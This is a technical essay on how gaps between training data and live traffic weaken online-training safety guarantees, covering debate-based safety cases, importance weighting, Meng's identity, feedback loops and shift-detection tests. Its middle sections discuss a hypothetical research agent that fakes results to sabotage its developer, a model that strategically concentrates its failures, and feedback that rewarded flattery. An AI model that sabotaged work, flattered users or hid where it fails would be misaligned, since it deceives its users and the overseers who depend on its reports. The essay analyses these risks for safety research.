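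Ryabchenko and colleagues offer a rule for skipping decisions whose feedback takes exceptionally long. Skipping can improve the bound even though each skipped decision is counted as a complete loss. If 1,000 decisions out of a million get their feedback only after 500,000 more decisions, their delays alone add about 22,000ρ to the bound, while skipping them adds 1,000ρ. The best guarantee on total regret therefore comes from learning nothing from them. This is reasonable if the slow decisions are scattered across all kinds of work, but if they are all database migrations, the model never learns to do migrations well.

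Christiano also assumes that the developer can train on all the data up to a given point. The invented assistant's pipeline discards every overnight run, and these make up 1% of its traffic. If each can lose up to ρ, their total loss can reach 0.01ρT. This grows in proportion to T, so the guaranteed bound on average loss never falls below 0.01ρ, however long the assistant runs. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book gives a similar example, a spam filter that gets feedback from users only on the emails it lets through. Christiano assumes that the AI sometimes acts at random, which would help the filter if it occasionally delivered an email it would normally block. Random actions do not help when a contract or a length limit removes the record afterwards, and removing records this way can also bias what the model learns from the rest.

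Online training needs an accurate reward even when the data are complete. Christiano's proof sketch uses the exact utility of each option, which he acknowledges nobody can compute, because the best decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. He instead aims for the trained model to do as well in expectation as an aligned model would, given what people know at the time.

A commenter on the post objected that the model can adapt to a new domain gradually, but the training signal has to be correct in that domain from the start. The signal therefore has to generalise even if the model doesn't. If ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery, for example, more frequent retraining would only have taught the model to flatter sooner. Christiano largely agrees. He regards the step from questions people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core part of the problem, and he proposed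 the low-stakes setting to isolate the search for a good objective.

The GPT-4o update is evidence against another reader's later suggestion that existing techniques mostly solve the low-stakes problem. Most of the updated model's replies were low-stakes, and the reward was still wrong.

The most obvious objection is that stakes are often high. Christiano's definition of low stakes requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize control of resources from people. Less dramatic failures can also make the bound too loose to be useful, because the worst possible decision sets ρ. Suppose a typical mistake by the coding assistant costs $10, but one command could destroy a bank's records at a cost of $10 million. With k at 1,000, Christiano's bound after a hundred million decisions allows an average loss of $1 million per decision, and the tighter one allows about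 $32,000, both too high to reassure the bank.

Christiano replies that he is deliberately solving only part of the problem, and that preventing catastrophes is the other part. He adds that low stakes do not make a situation safe. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in thousands of small steps, an AI could still do great harm if people did not understand the steps.

The last premise concerns gradient descent. A convex loss function is shaped like a bowl, so small downhill steps lead towards the lowest point, but the loss functions of neural networks have many separate valleys. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, Pfau (2025) notes that proofs of efficient convergence cover convex losses and usually do not apply to today's models.

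Christiano answers that poor optimisation should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that gradient descent can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly matched the theory, and he said he would change his view if the evidence changed. A commenter doubted that the best model training can find is the right comparison, since people or some other system might do the job better.

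Experiments alone are also a weak foundation. Orabona warns that fixed data sets are not adversarial, and that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, was found to fail on particular sequences of losses. The order of the data also matters because a neural network can forget what it has learned. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems, asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued training and whether anyone can calculate an upper limit on that rate. AISI knew of no earlier work on this. A model that forgets migrations during a month of training mostly on edits would have to learn them again, and no proof limits how often this can happen.

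### Online training in the debate safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Christiano's argument in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. Before deployment, the developer trains the agent through debates. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the developer rewards the systems accordingly. If honesty is the winning strategy when both sides play well, training should produce an agent that is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.

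Deployment may bring questions unlike those in training, and an agent that only appeared honest might start to behave differently. The developer therefore continues the debates on every answer and action, and retrains the agent every k steps with the same reward. This is meant to keep the error rate below a limit ε, which is somewhat higher than ε′. Buhl and colleagues also give a version of Christiano's bound that allows for remaining errors, ρk√T + ρε′T. Averaged over T steps, the first term shrinks as T grows but the second stays at ρε′, so if ε′ is 0.1%, the bound on average loss never falls below 0.001ρ.

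Buhl and colleagues call this step of the argument straightforward, but they want evidence that the developer has set up the online training correctly. For example, updates must be frequent enough to stop the agent from moving far from what it learned in the debates, and there must be an effective process for updating multiple copies of the model. Each copy adds to the latency because it makes its own decisions between updates. If each copy makes 100 decisions an hour and updates are hourly, one copy makes 100 decisions between updates, and a thousand copies make 100,000. A copy that misses an update also keeps its old behaviour.

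Neither example concerns coverage. In theory, the sketch has no distribution gap because a debate evaluates every action. In practice, a gap could arise in several ways. The debate protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind returns no answer to a question if small changes in the estimated probabilities would change the outcome. They consider this safe because the protocol doesn't give a false answer. But unless the developer assigns a reward to these cases, they drop out of the training data. UK AISI describes the same problem for models that may decline to answer, where abstaining can reduce risk but removes the responses to difficult inputs from training.

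Runs that crash or exceed a time limit could also drop out of training, as Composer's broken tool calls did. Debating every action in a twelve-hour research run would take a lot of compute, so a developer might debate only a sample, and a sample chosen for convenience could miss entire kinds of work. A stronger safety case would include, for each kind of task, the fraction of actions that were debated and the fraction that contributed to an update. AISI lists it as an open question whether any method can keep the error rate at ε during deployment.

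### How an average hides a failing region

The same overall error rate can affect users very differently, depending on where the errors fall. An error rate of 0.1% over ten million decisions means 10,000 errors. If they fall at random, a user who makes 100 requests has about a 10% chance of meeting at least one. But all 10,000 could come from one kind of request. Suppose overnight runs that change a live database make up 0.1% of the traffic, and the model fails at every one. A company that uses the assistant only for those runs would see 100 failures in 100 requests, while users who never make such runs would see none.

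In its research agenda, UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that strategically controls where they occur. A distribution gap can also concentrate errors, even if the model isn't acting strategically. If the pipeline drops the overnight runs, updates correct the model's mistakes in the other runs, and the remaining mistakes are concentrated in the overnight ones.

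Repeated checks give little protection against concentrated errors. The agenda suggests averaging over many outputs, but if the model always fails on one kind of input, the average will be wrong too. Buhl and colleagues propose accepting a research paper from the agent only if it passes several debates. If each debate has an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, three debates will all miss it 0.1% of the time. But if they miss it for a shared reason, such as the judge always being wrong about the topic, three debates are no better than one.

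In another part of their argument, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every error does as much damage as possible. They argue that sabotage would need more bad actions than the agent can take in one run. The developer resets the data centre after each run so that errors can't accumulate.

To judge whether sabotage could succeed in a single run, a developer would need to know the agent's error rate on the kind of work in that run, rather than its average over the whole deployment. Suppose sabotage needs at least 100 errors in a hypothetical run of 20,000 actions. At an average error rate of 0.1%, the agent would make about 20 errors, and sabotage would be very unlikely to succeed. But if the run consists entirely of work at which the agent fails 5% of the time, it would make about 1,000 errors.

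For settings where even one error is unacceptable, Buhl and colleagues hope to apply techniques like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. The developer could then correct some mistakes before they did harm. The reward would have to be based on predictions of an action's consequences, which are hardest to make in the kinds of work where nobody has yet seen any consequences.

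A guarantee for one region must be calculated using only the decisions from that region that reach training. The failing overnight runs account for 10,000 of the ten million decisions. If the pipeline keeps none of those 10,000, theory guarantees only that the model loses at most ρ on each.

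## How selection and feedback loops distort training data

When a pipeline keeps some kinds of work more often than others, importance weighting can give the underrepresented kinds more influence. It multiplies each record's influence by its region's share of deployment divided by that region's share of the training data. For the invented coding assistant, the weight is 0.93 for routine edits and 2.79 for database migrations, so the 180 migrations count as if there were 502. Weighting can't correct for the missing overnight runs, which make up 1% of deployment, because the training data contains none and their weight would require dividing by zero.

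In the earlier example, the harmful update slightly raised average success on held-out records from the pipeline, although it made the assistant much worse at migrations and overnight runs. With importance weights, average success on the same records falls from 89.1% to 88.2%, so the developer would have noticed the damage to migrations. Weighting would not have revealed the damage to overnight runs, because the weighted figures would be the same even if every one of those runs had failed.

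Weighting also works only if the migrations in the data resemble the ones that dropped out. If only easy migrations get through the pipeline, a weight of 2.79 counts each easy one nearly three times.

### What large weights cost

Weighting makes averages noisier because a few records can dominate them. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. A standard approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The assistant's 5,580 records have an effective size of about 5,030, a modest loss. If the pipeline kept 1% of migrations instead of 20%, only nine would remain, and the effective size would fall to about 930. Each migration would have 60 times the weight of an edit, so mislabelling one would do as much harm as mislabelling 60 edits.

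Importance weights may also lose their effect as a neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights changed the results early in training, but the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The effect also faded in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

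Importance weights affect a small model by determining which training examples it gets wrong. Their effect probably fades in a large network because it can fit every example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained this fading theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restores some of the effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of an unrelated penalty. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that L2 regularisation restores some of the effect.

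These networks saw the same images up to a thousand times. A model that trains on fresh data every few hours and uses each record once or twice is closer to the early stage of training, when weights still have an effect. The result therefore applies less strongly to online training than to repeated training on a fixed archive.

### Learning from a fixed log

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) reviews how to learn from a log of past decisions without making new ones. To estimate how well a new policy would perform from an old policy's records, a developer divides the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's. A coding agent makes a chain of decisions, so the developer multiplies these ratios over the whole run to get the run's weight. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new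 one might take.

Suppose the old policy chose between two commands by coin flip and the new one always chooses the first. The ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's is 2 when the recorded command is the first and 0 when it isn't. A run's weight is the product of these ratios, so over 20 steps, about one run in a million matches throughout and gets a weight of about a million. Even a ratio of 1.05 per step multiplies to about 130 over 100 steps. On-policy data avoid the problem because the two policies are nearly the same.

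Other methods estimate the value of each action in each situation instead of weighting whole runs. The log then has to cover the situations and actions, but not every sequence of them. However, these methods need stronger assumptions about the function that represents the values. For each pair of situation and action, Jiang and Xie divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs in the log, and they use the largest ratio to measure coverage. The number of records needed grows in proportion to this ratio.

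How much the log must cover depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that picks whichever policy looks best needs good data on every policy it might pick. Suppose a log contains 1,000 uses of one migration method, 80% of them successful, and four uses of another, all successful. This algorithm would choose the second method on the weak evidence of four successes. A pessimistic algorithm compares lower confidence limits, about 78% for the first method and 47% for the second, and chooses the first. It needs good data only on the policy it is meant to match, but it stays with the method the log covers well, even if the other is better.

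*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues on the limits of this approach. With enough data, an algorithm can get close to the best policy if the log covers that policy. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. The theorem treats each situation separately, but Jiang and Xie note that when values depend on shared features, the log needs to cover only those features. A model might therefore learn something about overnight runs from edits that use the same commands.

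A language model's log can also contain a prompt but lack good responses to it. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods trained directly on a fixed set of human comparisons need broader coverage than reinforcement learning on fresh responses does. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave both kinds of method the same human comparisons, and training on fresh responses did better on all four data sets. Their tests did not convincingly show that coverage caused the gap, which suggests that it is not the whole explanation. The fixed data helped more when its responses resembled those the model was already producing.

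### Meng's identity

Selection also distorts the figures that developers use to judge a model. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error. Let f be the fraction of cases that the data include, σ the standard deviation of the quantity of interest across all cases, and ρ the correlation between that quantity and being included. The average in the data minus the true average is then

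ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

To prove the formula, let R be 1 for each case in the data and 0 for every other case, and let G be the quantity of interest. The average of G among included cases is the mean of RG divided by the mean of R, which is f. Subtracting the mean of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and G, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The formula holds however the cases were selected, provided the recorded values are correct.

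Suppose users have a million conversations with a chatbot, find half of them satisfactory, and leave feedback on 1%. If the correlation between being satisfied and leaving feedback is 0.05, the feedback shows about 75% satisfaction instead of 50%. The error of 25 percentage points is the correlation multiplied by 0.5, the standard deviation of a half-and-half outcome, and by 9.95, the square root of the ratio of conversations without feedback to those with it. The 10,000 responses estimate satisfaction about as accurately as four conversations chosen at random.

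A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but here it means that satisfied users respond 1.5% of the time and dissatisfied users 0.5%. That is 7,500 responses from one half and 2,500 from the other. When responses are rare, a large difference in behaviour produces only a small correlation. The size of the error also depends heavily on the fraction who respond:

| Conversations with feedback | Error at correlation 0.05 | Equivalent random sample |
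|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 points | 4 |
| 10% | 7.5 points | 44 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 400 |
| 90% | 0.8 points | 3,600 |

Ten times the traffic would leave every row unchanged, but it would shrink the usual margin of error on the 75% figure from 0.9 points to 0.3. The developer would then be more confident in a number that is just as wrong, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

Meng's own example has a much weaker correlation: about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random responses would. In the chatbot example, a correlation of 0.005 would produce an error of 2.5 points, still enough to hide the gain from a typical update.

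Nobody can calculate the correlation from the feedback alone, because it includes only people who responded. An audit sample of randomly chosen conversations solves this. If graders can judge satisfaction accurately, an estimate from 100 such conversations would typically be off by about five points, far less than the estimate from the 10,000 responses.

Weighting each response by one over the user's chance of responding would remove the bias on average, but developers rarely know those chances. They can estimate them, for example with a classifier, but small errors can change the weights a lot. If a user's true chance is 0.5% and the estimate is 0.1%, the weight is 1,000 instead of 200. Meng's formula also applies to the average adjustment that an update makes to each parameter, so feedback that gives biased measurements can also push training in the wrong direction, as the thumbs ratings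 probably did with GPT-4o.

### Outcomes that depend on the model's choice

Sometimes the model's decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives hiring and predicting reoffending as examples. A company learns how well applicants work only if it hires them, and whether prisoners reoffend is known only for those who are released.

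Suppose the assistant receives 900 migrations, attempts the 600 it classifies as safe, and hands the other 300 back to the engineers. It succeeds on 90% of its attempts, but the data don't show whether it was right to decline the rest.

Random exploration provides some of the missing outcomes. If the assistant attempts a random 5% of the 300 declined migrations, it makes 15 attempts, each representing 20 migrations. If six succeed, the estimated success rate is 40% on the declined migrations and 73% on all 900. The 40% estimate has a standard error of about 13 points, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 60%. Halving that error takes four times as many attempts, which at a 40% success rate means 36 failures instead of nine.

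Those failures affect real users. Jiang and Xie note that some online systems, such as recommenders, often include a little random exploration to make their logs more useful, but that experimenting on patients or customers can have serious consequences. A developer can reduce the risk by running the exploratory migrations on a copy of the database. Exploration is hardest to justify where a mistake would do serious harm, which is also where a cautious model has probably declined most often.

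Language models explore a little because they choose their words partly at random, but they mostly produce responses that were already likely. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this limited exploration is enough by rewarding several models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts have only a 39% chance of including at least one success, and live traffic usually provides one attempt per request.

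The failure depends on an all-or-nothing reward. When Clay and colleagues also gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, they found that a sufficiently detailed and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it had almost never produced. Such a reward is easy to write for a known sentence. For a migration, a developer might reward each table that arrives intact, but a user's thumbs-up gives no partial credit.

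*The Coverage Principle* (2025) likewise holds that later training depends on whether the original model gives good responses a reasonable probability. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues more optimistically that, with large enough batches, each update makes the model's next responses more informative, which makes the following update more accurate, even without deliberate exploration. The two results are compatible if good responses are common enough to appear in a batch. Both concern responses to prompts that the model receives, so neither helps with a region whose prompts never reach training.

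Clay and colleagues also tried using random numbers as rewards. If a model already tended to answer correctly, training it this way on a narrow set of maths prompts could still improve its maths, because the random rewards mostly reinforced correct answers. Random rewards across a broad set of prompts made the model worse. A rising score in a well-covered region is therefore weak evidence that the feedback there contains useful information.

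### A runaway loop, step by step

Ensign and colleagues studied what happens when a system's decisions determine its future data. Some police departments use software that predicts where crime will occur from records of past incidents. Officers go where the software predicts crime, and what they find there enters the next round of training.

Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, someone adds another ball of the same colour.

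Suppose first that both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. The share of visits to each eventually settles at a value that depends on the initial balls and on luck. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely, so the records don't show that the crime rates are equal, however long they run.

If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then under the urn model the officer eventually goes to B every time. Each area gains balls in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its number of visits, and its number of visits depends on the balls it already has. B's small advantage therefore compounds until A almost disappears from the data.

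Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, A gets 46.4% of visits in this example under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, close to its fair share of 47.6%. But if the crime rates are 10% and 30%, A gets 17.7% instead of 25%. The distortion is worse when the neighbourhoods differ more, which is when a prediction would be most useful.

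Their remedy is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often the officer visits each neighbourhood. If 90% of visits are to A, the system drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. If crime rates are equal, 90 visits to A and 10 to B then add the same number of balls on average. This works like importance weighting, and it too fails if the officer never visits one neighbourhood.

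Ensign and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use implied that, of the visits to the two regions with the most recorded incidents, 56.7% should go to the first. Using only discovered incidents, the urn model sent every visit there. The correction brought both the urn model and PredPol, a commercial program, close to the right share, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The proofs and simulations assume that officers find, and residents report, crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reports are biased and that their correction might fail as a result.

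An AI assistant's past performance influences which tasks its users bring to it. Suppose users repeat a kind of task only if the last attempt succeeded, and new users replace those who leave, with the same mix of tasks as those who remain. If the assistant succeeded at 90% of edits and 80% of migrations, migrations would fall from 9.1% to 3.0% of the two combined in ten rounds, even if the model never changed. Training would probably speed up this decline, because the model would get less practice at migrations as they became rarer.

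Police departments receive reports from neighbourhoods they don't patrol, but a developer usually has no record of the migrations that engineers now do by hand. Auditing a sample of traffic cannot reveal them either, because engineers no longer send them to the model. The training data could therefore match the deployment distribution perfectly while both narrow towards the tasks the model already does well.

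### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that affect the data they are later used on. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, the model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, and performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

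Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least γ. Its slope must change at a rate of at most β as the data or parameters change. And a change of one unit in the parameters must move the data distribution by at most ε. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never reach a stable model if any one of the conditions is missing. In a simple case, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the model's prediction reaches one half, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

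A stable model can still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data react weakly enough to the model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful. It gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

Their algebra can describe the invented assistant. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be its skill at migrations, and let demand, the number of migrations that users bring, be 0.75θ in some unit. The benefit is skill times demand, minus θ²/2 for the capacity that this skill takes away from other work. At full skill, the benefit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. But the best skill level for a demand of 0.75 is 0.75, so retraining lowers the skill to that level. Demand then falls to 0.56, and the benefit drops to 0.14. Another round of retraining lowers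 the benefit to 0.08, and further rounds move it towards zero. Each new version is better than the last on the most recent data, but users end up worse off after each release because demand falls in response.

To avoid this, Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data change depending on which model is deployed, then using that estimate to choose a model. A developer would have to deploy varied models to make the estimate, which is another form of exploration.

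Minimising performative risk can favour a less accurate model. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of their constants, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, because its forecast makes the coin more predictable. An assistant optimised this way might steer its users towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

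Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory in terms of a model's predictions instead of its parameters. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues prove that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one reaches stability in more cases. Older data would also preserve some records of tasks that users no longer bring, although those data are no longer on-policy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that methods for reaching stability may favour models that produce less varied data.

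The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but users remember how an assistant behaved before. If an update ruins an engineer's migrations and the assistant's developer restores the previous version the next day, the engineer may still do the next migration by hand, and the restored version's data will then lack that task.

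## Statistical comparison of training data with live traffic

The gaps in the invented assistant's training data were easy to see because its traffic was already sorted into three regions. Real traffic is unsorted text. If a developer can draw one random sample from all traffic and another from the data that updated the model, they can use statistical methods to find the regions and see where the two samples differ.

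### Clusters and their shares

The developer first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that lie close together, using the training and live samples combined. The developer reads a few inputs from each cluster to learn what it contains, and compares the cluster's share of the training sample with its share of the live sample.

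Suppose the developer draws 1,000 sessions from the assistant's traffic and 1,000 of its training records, and the clusters match the three regions. On average, the traffic sample contains 900 edits, 90 migrations and 10 overnight runs, and the training sample contains 968, 32 and 0. A chi-squared test compares each count with the count expected if both samples had the same share of inputs in each cluster. It squares each difference, divides the square by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is about 40, which two samples from the same distribution would reach about twice in a billion tries. With only 100 inputs from each source, in the same proportions as before, the total would be about 4, which two samples from the same distribution would exceed about one time in seven.

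### The classifier test

Unlike clustering, the classifier test doesn't require the developer to decide how finely to divide the inputs. In the version described in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), the developer labels equal numbers of training records and traffic inputs by source, shuffles them, and splits them into two parts. The developer then trains a classifier on the first part to predict the source, measures its accuracy on the second, and compares that accuracy with guessing. If both samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can average better than 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time.

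The accuracy also measures how different the samples are, from 50% for no detectable difference to 100% for complete separation. But small regions barely affect it. For the invented assistant, the best rule based on region is to guess "training" for every edit and "traffic" for everything else. This is right for 96.8% of training records and 10% of traffic, an average of only 53.4%, even though one region is entirely missing from the training data. If the missing overnight runs were the only gap, the best possible accuracy would be 50.5%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, the developer would need about 62,000 held-out inputs for an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

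A cluster containing only the overnight runs would show the same gap with far less data. Samples of 1,000 from each source would contain about ten such runs, all from traffic, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But the developer has to know which cluster to check, because someone who checks 50 clusters will find a coincidence this large in one of them about one time in twenty.

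If the classifier gives a probability f that an input came from traffic, the odds f/(1 − f) estimate the density ratio, which is how much more common that kind of input is in traffic than in training. Let p(x) be the density of input x in traffic and q(x) its density in training. With equal samples, the correct probability is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so the odds are p(x)/q(x). For a migration, f should be about 0.74 and the odds 2.79, which is the importance weight from the previous section. If the samples differ in size, the developer divides the odds by the ratio of traffic examples to training examples. For an overnight run, f should approach 1, where small errors in f change the ratio greatly. An estimate of 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.999 gives 999.

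The developer can then sort the traffic by these odds and read the inputs at the top. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is supposed to be split at random into training and test images. Its tests detected a difference between the two sets, and many of the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to one set were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The assistant's overnight runs should appear near the top of the list even if the classifier's overall accuracy is barely above 50%, provided the classifier has enough of them to learn from.

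Some differences between the samples have nothing to do with coverage. If the pipeline replaces customers' names with a placeholder before training, a classifier can recognise training records by the placeholder and score close to 100%. The developer should process both samples the same way before running the test. The test also uses up data, because inputs that train the classifier can't be used to measure its accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives this as a reason to avoid the test for small samples. Rotating which parts of the data train the classifier and which measure its accuracy recovers some of the loss.

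### Kernel tests and tests of single measurements

A kernel test compares the samples without training a classifier. The kernel scores how similar two inputs are, usually from 1 for identical embeddings to almost 0 for distant ones. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. If the samples come from the same distribution, these terms roughly cancel. The developer shuffles the source labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time to find out how large a value chance would produce.

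If the kernel gives 1 to two inputs from the same region and 0 to any other pair, the statistic equals the sum of the squared differences between each region's share of the training data and its share of live traffic. For the assistant, that sum is about 0.0080, of which the missing overnight runs contribute 0.0001. Because the differences are squared, a small region affects the statistic even less than it affects the classifier's accuracy.

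Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that the kernel test requires the developer to choose the embedding and kernel by hand, and that its result is in units that are hard to interpret. They compared it with the classifier test on conference papers from different areas of machine learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, the classifier test detected the difference between all five pairs of areas every time, and the standard kernel test detected it 88% to 100% of the time. These differences between whole subjects were much larger than a missing 1%.

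A simpler option is to test each number in the embedding separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the fraction of inputs below each value. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) points out that separate tests miss a change that affects only correlations. For example, half the sessions in both samples might be long and half might happen at night, but in live traffic, most of the long ones might happen at night. Length and time of day would each match, but the training data would still contain too few long night-time sessions.

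### What benchmark studies found

Rabanser and colleagues altered images in two standard collections and measured how often each method detected the change. The best method ran KS tests on the outputs of an existing image classifier. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images from the altered set and 79% with 10,000. The classifier test detected only 21% with 100 images but 67% with 10,000. When a shift affected a tenth of the images, the best method detected 25% with 100 images and 66% with 10,000.

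In one of their shifts, which closely resembles a distribution gap, they removed some or all of the images in one of the ten classes. The best method detected this 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. A region that makes up 1% of traffic would be harder to detect.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) examined false alarms by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census records, sometimes shifting people's ages. When nothing had changed, a histogram-based score popular in industry raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. The KS test detected up to 90% of the real shifts and the classifier test up to 46%, but the kernel test with default settings detected almost none. The KS test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days in 30, fewer than the 1.5 days its 5% threshold should produce, so Singh's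 ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

A developer who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 lowers that to 5%, but Singh found that this kind of correction can make real changes harder to detect. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) reports that KS and kernel tests both detected every level of drift in its experiments. In one set-up, the kernel test also detected drift where there was none.

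What to compare can matter more than which test to use. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort news stories by topic. The models received 200 ordinary inputs, then 200 in which the topics had different shares. Detectors that measured how far each input lay from the reference data, or how confident the model was, caught 0% to 1% of these changes, because each story still looked ordinary by itself. A chi-squared test on the shares of the model's predicted topics caught 95% for a small model and 99% for a larger one, after about 36 inputs. It gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the 5% target.

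These results come mostly from simulated changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that researchers usually don't know when real data changed, so they insert changes themselves, and their results may not carry over to real use.

A detected difference may also be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on objects photographed from one side and tested it on photographs of the other side. Their methods easily detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) likewise separates observing a change from judging whether it does harm. To judge harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest grading the model's answers on the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to live use, which takes hundreds or thousands of times fewer labels than grading everything.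 *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with labels from another language model, which triggered the alarm sooner in simulations.

### How much real prompts change

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured changes in real conversations and tested how those changes affected model performance. They used WildChat, a collection of a million queries from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers use their data. They kept the first message and response from 479,000 English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and divided them by time, user group and location. They grouped users by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

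For each of 192 pairings, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one model on one part of WildChat and a second model on the part that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o then judged which model's response was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the shift between the two parts with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 when two sets of text are alike and close to 0 when they are very different.

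| Training and test prompts differ by | MAUVE | Mismatched model loses | Mismatched model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 73% average loss, is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The figure does not mean that response quality fell by 73%, because a judge can consistently prefer one response even if the difference is slight.

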